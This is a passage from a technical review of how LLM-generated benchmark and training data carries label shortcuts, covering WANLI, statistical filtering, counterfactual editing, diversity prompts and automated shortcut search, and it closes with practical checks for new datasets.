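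The gap on DROP is larger, but the sample of human-written questions used to measure it was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample and 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test set, which is close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. On a larger set of human-written questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama scored 70.9. The generated questions were easier than this larger set by about 7 points for o3-mini and 4 for Llama, compared with 17 and 24 points for the hard sample.

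Gill and colleagues could not fully explain why the sample was so hard. If the passages made it hard, the small sample is still the fairer comparison, because the generated questions came from the same passages. But if the sample happened to include unusually hard human questions, it exaggerates the gap.

This problem doesn't arise for CondaQA, where o3-mini and Llama score about the same on the human sample as on the full development set. The generated CondaQA questions do seem easier for most models, by from near zero to 14 points.

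### Easier doesn't mean full of shortcuts

Gill and colleagues suggest that generated items may contain systematic patterns that help models, but they also found a simpler difference in length. In CondaQA, the human questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. About two thirds of the human questions were longer than 20 words, compared with about a quarter of the generated ones. For example, a person might ask whether inexperienced sailors could steer by a faint star to within one compass degree on a cloudless night. Answering that requires keeping track of several conditions, and shorter questions usually have fewer.

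Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their step-by-step prompts and filters may have made the generated items more valid but easier. They then kept only items on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removed ambiguous questions and probably some hard ones.

Clues in the questions alone can't explain why GPT-4o's consistency rose from 37% to 48%. In a CondaQA group, the question stays the same while the passage changes, and some of the changes alter the answer. A model that guessed from the question alone would give the same answer each time and get the group wrong. Clues in the edited passages could explain the rise, for example if GPT-4 Turbo always removed a negation in the same way.

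Gill and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to have models answer the questions without the passages. It would have to include both the human-written and the generated questions, because CondaQA's answers are mostly "yes", "no" or "don't know", and a model can get some of those right by luck or general knowledge.

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the equivalent is to hide the question and show only the answer options. With four options, guessing scores 25%. Writing one right answer and three wrong ones is much like writing true and false captions, so an LLM could leave similar clues, such as making the right answer longer or more carefully qualified.

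As with SEA-NLI, even if a model not trained on the options scored near chance, the options could still contain patterns peculiar to the LLM that wrote them. Detecting those patterns requires training a classifier on the options and their answers, which takes more examples than many test-only benchmarks contain. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model may use general knowledge to recognise the true statement among the four.

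### Models tested on their own questions

When a model takes a test that it wrote, it might do better than other models because the questions suit its habits or avoid its weaknesses. One can't measure this by comparing its scores on its own test and on others, because some LLMs write easier tests than others. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, correct for difficulty in two steps:

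1. On each test, subtract the average score of all the models from the score of the model in question. The result is its lead on that test.
2. Subtract its average lead on the other models' tests from its lead on its own.

They call the result the *bias factor*. If a model is 5 points ahead of the average on its own test and 3 points ahead on the others, its bias factor is 0.02.

Six LLMs wrote versions of six datasets, and each LLM then took all the tests. The tasks were recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text, and rating how similar two sentences are. The table gives each LLM's average bias factor, recalculated from its results on the six datasets.

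| Model | Average bias factor |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.020 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.016 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.035 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.016 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.062 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models are biased towards their own data and larger ones are not. But the average they report for Llama-3-70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six results, not their mean. With the correct figure, the smaller model has the higher bias factor only in the Mixtral pair. Even in that pair, a single result of 0.223, on pairs of tweets, makes up more than half of Mixtral-8x7B's total.

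The advantage averages only about 1 point across all six models. Each dataset has 200 test examples, so many of the individual results could be due to chance, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both had an advantage of more than 11 points on a dataset of flight enquiries.

CondaQA and DROP allow a rough check on a different task, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated questions and also took both tests. It had no clear advantage on its own questions. Its accuracy on CondaQA rose by 3 points from the human to the generated version, while the other four models gained an average of about 8. On DROP it gained 22.5 points and the others gained about 20. GPT-4o and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, gained more on CondaQA than Llama and Qwen did, but with so few questions that may be due to chance.

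## Can LLM-generated data be made with fewer shortcuts?

Proebsting and Poliak gave each LLM one prompt with one worked example and analysed the output unfiltered. Their results therefore apply to roughly the simplest way to generate a dataset. Other researchers have varied the prompts, filtered the output or had people label it. At least one of the resulting datasets, WANLI, has weaker clues in its hypotheses than the crowd-written corpus it was based on.

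### WANLI, step by step

To find the hard examples in MultiNLI, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, first trained RoBERTa on the corpus for five passes and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label after each pass. They then picked the quarter of the examples (98,176) on which this probability varied most. High variation can be a sign that an example is an exception to a shortcut. For instance, if a model has learned to associate "not" with contradiction, its prediction may keep changing on an entailment that contains "not".

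They built a separate prompt around each hard example, adding the four examples with the same label whose RoBERTa representations were closest to its own. These neighbours tended to share the hard example's kind of reasoning more than its subject. In one group, the hard example's premise gives a "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and its hypothesis gives a 95 percent chance of a defect. Its neighbours involve similar subtractions about states, seasons and households. Prompted for another pair with the same relationship, GPT-3 wrote that 1 percent of the seats were vacant and 99 percent were occupied.

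GPT-3 produced 372,404 pairs this way, premises included. Liu and colleagues threw out 79,278 in which the two sentences were identical and 4,732 that copied an example from the prompt. To find the hard pairs among the rest, they went back to the saved versions of RoBERTa and computed

σ = max over labels y of SD(p₁(y), …, p₅(y)),

where SD is the standard deviation and p₁(y) to p₅(y) are the probabilities that the five versions give to label y. If the probability of contradiction runs 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, its standard deviation is 0.23. If it stays between 0.97 and 0.99, the standard deviation is at most 0.01. They kept the half of the pairs with the highest σ.

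Finally, crowdworkers labelled 118,724 of these pairs, two workers to a pair, and could also edit or discard them. Their labels replaced the intended ones. If GPT-3 used a stock phrase whenever its prompt contained contradictions, but the resulting pair was really neutral, the workers' label weakened the link between phrase and label. GPT-3's output evidently often didn't match the intended label, since only 15% of the 107,885 pairs in the finished dataset are contradictions, although the filter had kept equal numbers for each intended label. The human work made up nearly all of the cost, about $28,500 at 12 cents a label, compared with $678 for GPT-3.

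### The clues that remained

Given only the hypotheses, fastText reached 41.6% accuracy on a version of WANLI with equally common labels and 49.6% on MultiNLI cut to the same size. Guessing would score 33.3%, so fastText's gain over chance on WANLI was about half its gain on MultiNLI.

However, some clues had moved from the hypotheses to the premises. Each MultiNLI premise appears with all three labels, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label. GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every WANLI pair, and a classifier given only these premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than one given only the hypotheses.

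The words that correlate with a label also changed. "Not" and "no" correlate with a label in both datasets, but most of WANLI's other correlated words are new, and some, such as "second" and "was", have no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the new correlations came from the prompts, which used different examples for each label and a slightly different format.

Part of the drop from 49.6% to 41.6% may come from noisier labels, which lower any classifier's score. When two workers chose different labels for an unedited pair, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 such pairs and agreed with each other on only 49%. Even when given both sentences, RoBERTa scored 75% on WANLI's test set after training on WANLI, compared with 90% when trained and tested on MultiNLI.

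The effect on training is clearer. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, and on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models.

| Training data | Examples | HANS (%) | Adversarial NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 71.2 | 29.0 |
| MultiNLI, hardest examples | 103,000 | 74.9 | 32.7 |
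| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 |

Models trained on WANLI scored 11 points higher on HANS and 9 points higher on Adversarial NLI than models trained on the full MultiNLI, with about a quarter of the examples. Selecting hard examples can't explain this by itself, since training on the hardest part of MultiNLI gave no better HANS results than training on all of it. The other possible causes are the changing prompts, GPT-3's new premises, the filter and the human labels. Liu and colleagues could not test these separately because each variant would have needed its own large round of paid labelling, so nobody knows which steps a cheaper project could leave out.

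In early trials, workers who edited GPT-3's text freely often brought back the familiar artifacts, so Liu and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used an edited version only if both workers had changed the pair. Just 3.5% of the finished pairs are edited.

### Filtering by word-label statistics

A program can also do the filtering by counting. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained GPT-2 on SNLI to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. They used RoBERTa to discard pairs whose labels looked wrong, then built up a new dataset in batches:

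1. For every feature, compute Gardner and colleagues' z-score in the pairs accepted so far.
2. For each label, list the features with the highest scores.
3. Take the next batch, and reject any pair that contains a feature listed for its own label.
4. Add the others to the dataset and start again.

If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects new contradictions that contain it but can accept entailments that do. The word's association with contradiction then weakens as the dataset grows. The features were single words, pairs of words, the length of the hypothesis (alone and relative to the premise), the overlap between the sentences, and the label predicted by a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis. The last feature lets the filter act on clues that nobody has identified.

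The filter rejected about 85% of the examples GPT-2 generated after ordinary training on SNLI. GPT-2 had learned the crowdworkers' habits along with the task, and Wu and colleagues warn that adding its unfiltered output to SNLI would have strengthened those habits in the dataset. To reduce rejections, they ran the filter on SNLI itself and trained GPT-2 further on the result, making the accepted examples more likely and the particular words that had caused rejections less likely.

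They then trained BERT on the original and filtered data. SNLI-hard consists of the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. For the HANS column, they applied the same procedure to MultiNLI.

| Training data | SNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 88.1 | 82.8 | 67.7 |

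Filtering the original pairs as well gave the best results on the hard tests but lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by 2 points. Some of that loss is desirable, since a model that stops using the shortcuts should do worse on examples where they work. The HANS scores varied by several points between training runs. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, which improved by 3 points on HANS.

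Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding each set of new pairs to MultiNLI. Adding Wu and colleagues' set of roughly 361,000 pairs raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 78.1% to 80.5%, while adding WANLI's 103,000 raised it to 82.0%. On Adversarial NLI, accuracy was 33.4% with Wu and colleagues' pairs and 36.8% with WANLI's. WANLI's advantage may come partly from how each team used RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues kept pairs that RoBERTa classified with high confidence, which improves the labels but probably favours easy examples, whereas Liu and colleagues kept pairs on which its predictions varied and paid people to label them.

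Filtering removes a lot of data when a clue has high coverage. Balancing "swimming" across the labels in GPT-4's data for the SNLI experiment would mean deleting about 14,300 contradictions, or 32% of them, and other clues, such as libraries, cats and cooking, would remain. Filtering also can't add examples the LLM failed to write, such as several thousand entailments about swimming.

### Giving the same phrase a different label

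Counterfactual generation does supply such examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, describes an attempt to do this for SNLI. It scores each word pair w for a label l by

log count(w, l) × log (p(l|w) / p(l)).

The logarithm of the count stops very common phrases from dominating. "Nobody is" always indicates contradiction and scores 8.3. "In the" is used nearly twenty times as often, but its probability is only 0.42 and it scores about 2.2.

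For examples with high-scoring pairs, GPT-5 mini then edited the premise, changing as few words as it could, so that the same hypothesis had a new label. With the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, the new premise put the boys' trampoline indoors. Entailments became contradictions and vice versa, while neutral examples became one or the other in equal numbers. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each result.

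Every suspect phrase now occurs equally often with its old label and a new one, so the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" falls from 1.00 to 0.50. ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, trained on 14,631 original examples, one counterfactual for each, and 29,262 SNLI examples randomly redrawn for each pass. The share of separate test pairs in which it labelled both the original and the counterfactual correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the added SNLI examples, the gain was the same but SNLI accuracy dropped to 84.1%.

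The paper treats a probability of 0.50 as chance, but that isn't quite right with three labels. None of the counterfactuals are neutral, so neutral examples make up only a sixth of the combined set. A hypothesis containing a phrase typical of neutral hypotheses, such as "tall human", is still neutral with probability 0.50, three times the average. "Nobody is" no longer separates contradiction from entailment, but a hypothesis containing it is almost never neutral.

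The paper also reports that a hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.3% on the new test set, compared with 61.6% on SNLI. Every hypothesis in the new set appears twice with different labels, so no such classifier could exceed 50%, and the low score doesn't show whether clues remain.

The edits may have introduced new shortcuts. To make "A tall human standing" an entailment, GPT-5 mini added "tall" to the premise, which increased its word overlap with the hypothesis. If it did this regularly, overlap would predict entailment. Certain words might also become common in premises edited to produce contradictions. A premise-only classifier could detect such words, but the paper reports no premise-only test.

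A clue that requires both sentences would be more troublesome. If a model can tell GPT-5 mini's premises from the original captions by their style, it can guess the usual label from the hypothesis and switch to another when the premise looks edited. GPT-5 mini edited the test premises too, so this trick would raise the score that the paper uses to measure robustness. Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 handwritten edits would be a fairer test, because recognising GPT-5 mini's style wouldn't help a model there.

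### Changing the prompt and the sampling

All these methods repair data after an LLM has written it. One could also try to remove the causes of repetition and copying: an LLM's strong tendency to use certain phrases, its lack of a record of earlier answers, and a prompt that always contains the same example.

Two studies measured changes of this kind. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) used GPT-3 to write data for eight classification tasks, such as detecting clickbait and sorting medical sentences. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) used five LLMs to paraphrase news, film reviews and spoken commands from six datasets. Its methods came from crowdsourcing, where requesters had used them to get more varied text from workers.

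| Change | Study | Cause it addresses | Effect on variety | Effect on label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 | Chung and colleagues | strong preferences | rose | fell |
| Make frequent tokens less likely | Chung and colleagues | no record of earlier answers | rose | fell further |
| Start with human examples and rotate them | Chung and colleagues | one fixed example | rose slightly | rose |
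| Ban telling words from earlier answers | Cegin and colleagues | no record of earlier answers | 2% to 10% more different words | no errors found |
| Show unusual earlier answers | Cegin and colleagues | no record of earlier answers | rose in a third of cases, fell in about half | no errors found |

A higher temperature evens out the LLM's word probabilities everywhere, including where only one or two words would make the label correct, which explains the loss of accuracy. Chung and colleagues found that when data was generated with both a high temperature and token suppression, correcting its labels made classifiers trained on it 14.4 points more accurate. They mostly used classifiers trained on the original human data in place of human correctors, so people might do better or worse.

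Their token suppression counts the tokens an LLM has written so far and lowers the probability of the 100 most frequent. Any token that makes up 1% or more of the output gets the full penalty, which divides its odds by about 1,800. "Swimming" makes up roughly 1.3% of GPT-4's hypotheses, so the penalty would have made it very rare. It would have done the same to "a", which is hard to avoid when writing captions. The penalty also ignores labels. To prevent shortcuts, it would make more sense to keep a separate count for each label and penalise a word only under the labels where it is over-represented.

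Banning words comes closer to this. Cegin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the first round of paraphrases and told the LLM to avoid the three words that best identified each label. The number of different words rose in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. They did not find the increase statistically significant, although a rise in all 30 is unlikely to be due to chance. Classifiers trained on the paraphrases did not improve consistently.

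Showing the LLM three unusual earlier paraphrases as hints had the opposite results. Variety often fell, perhaps because the LLM copied the hints, so reducing one cause of repetition may introduce the other. But these paraphrases made the best training data. Mistral did significantly better when fine-tuned on them than on paraphrases from ordinary prompts in 14 of the 30 combinations, and BERT did in 2. Neither model ever did significantly worse.

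None of this shows directly that shortcuts became weaker. The tasks have only one text per example, so a classifier can't be tested with the premise hidden, and neither study reports how reliably single words predicted the labels. With more variety, each clue appears in fewer examples, but it may still predict the label just as reliably when it does appear. A classifier that can use the full vocabulary might therefore still do well.

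WANLI, which used tens of thousands of different prompts, is the best evidence in NLI that rotating the examples in prompts reduces shortcuts, though its other steps may be responsible. Rotation works only if the examples for a label don't share a pattern. Each WANLI prompt contained five MultiNLI examples with the same label, so if several of the contradictions contained "not", GPT-3 was shown that pattern again. "Not" and "no" were among the few clues to the label that remained in WANLI.

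A model can be told to avoid writing habits that are known to create shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's instructions to avoid MultiNLI's best-known clues made those clues much weaker, but their test couldn't detect whether the instructions also produced new habits.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Bans and instructions only work on clues that someone has already found. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) presents an automated search for clues that nobody has listed in advance. An LLM reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

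The LLM proposed 625 patterns from a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI examples. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether each was linked to a label in one part of the sample, checked that the link held in the other part, and selected the ten best.

Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether trained models used these patterns. GPT-4o edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the label, and another LLM checked the edits. If a model's probability for the associated label clearly fell, they concluded that the model relied on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the models' probability of entailment by 15 points on average.

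The pattern most strongly linked to a label, a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, had no reliable effect on either model. It multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten but occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so learning it would have helped the models little in training. As with single words, how often the pattern occurs mattered more than how well it predicts the label.

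Most of the ten patterns involve overlap, negation or length, which researchers already knew about. The search may be more useful on unfamiliar data. In a collection of online comments, the ten words most strongly tied to the label "toxic" were all insults, but UNMASK also found that mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation predicted the label. With one method of retraining BERT, the patterns raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of comments to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for the best single-word method. With another, single words did better, at 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the patterns.

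UNMASK can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts of meaning, topic and style, which LLM-written data may well contain. For example, a rule can count the word "swimming" but would struggle to capture "a leisure activity in a pleasant place". The edits are also imperfect, since only 94 of the 100 checked preserved the label, and an edit may change more than the intended pattern.

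### Checks before release

The SNLI experiment suggests four simple checks for a new dataset. The last two are worth trying on a pilot batch first. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in at least 22% of its contradictions, so a pilot with 300 captions would have contained the phrase about 67 times, which would have revealed the problem early enough to change the prompt.

1. *Train partial-input classifiers.* Train one on the hypotheses and another on the premises, both from scratch on the new data, and test them on held-out examples. In a multiple-choice test, hide the question. Compare the scores with the majority-class baseline and with a human-written dataset of the same size, as Liu and colleagues did. These classifiers miss any shortcut that needs both parts, such as word overlap, and they don't identify the clue. A small dataset may also hold too few examples to train them. If the developers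 have already used a classifier to filter the data, they need a different kind for this check, because the data will look clean to the first one by construction.

2. *Plot accuracy against the number of words.* Choose the n most informative words on the training part, train naive Bayes on them alone, and raise n from 1 to 50. A steep start, like the one for all three LLMs' datasets, means that a few words give away many labels and that changing the prompt might help. A flat curve doesn't rule out hundreds of weak clues, or clues in word order and length. If the program converts everything to lower case, it will also miss the difference between "The" and "the", which mattered a great deal for Mistral.

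3. *Count repeated phrases under each label.* Count sequences of three to five words instead of whole sentences, since a stock phrase can follow any subject. SNLI offers a rough reference point, because even the most common of its five most typical contradiction words covers only 3.2% of the contradictions. A phrase with several times that coverage under one label deserves attention. This count misses an idea that the LLM expresses in different words each time. Comparing embeddings within each label can reveal some of those cases, though captions of similar photos will look alike anyway.

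4. *Compare the data with the prompt.* For every word in the prompt's examples, compute the probability of each label given the word, and see whether the word favours the label of the example that contains it. This would have caught Mistral's "There", "The" and "couch". It would have missed Mistral's "bench" and GPT-4's swimming pools, which aren't in the prompt. Nor does a match prove copying. To find out, generate a second pilot batch with different examples and see which words change.

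After any repair, the developers should retrain the classifiers from scratch, because once one clue is removed, a new classifier may learn another that was unnecessary before.
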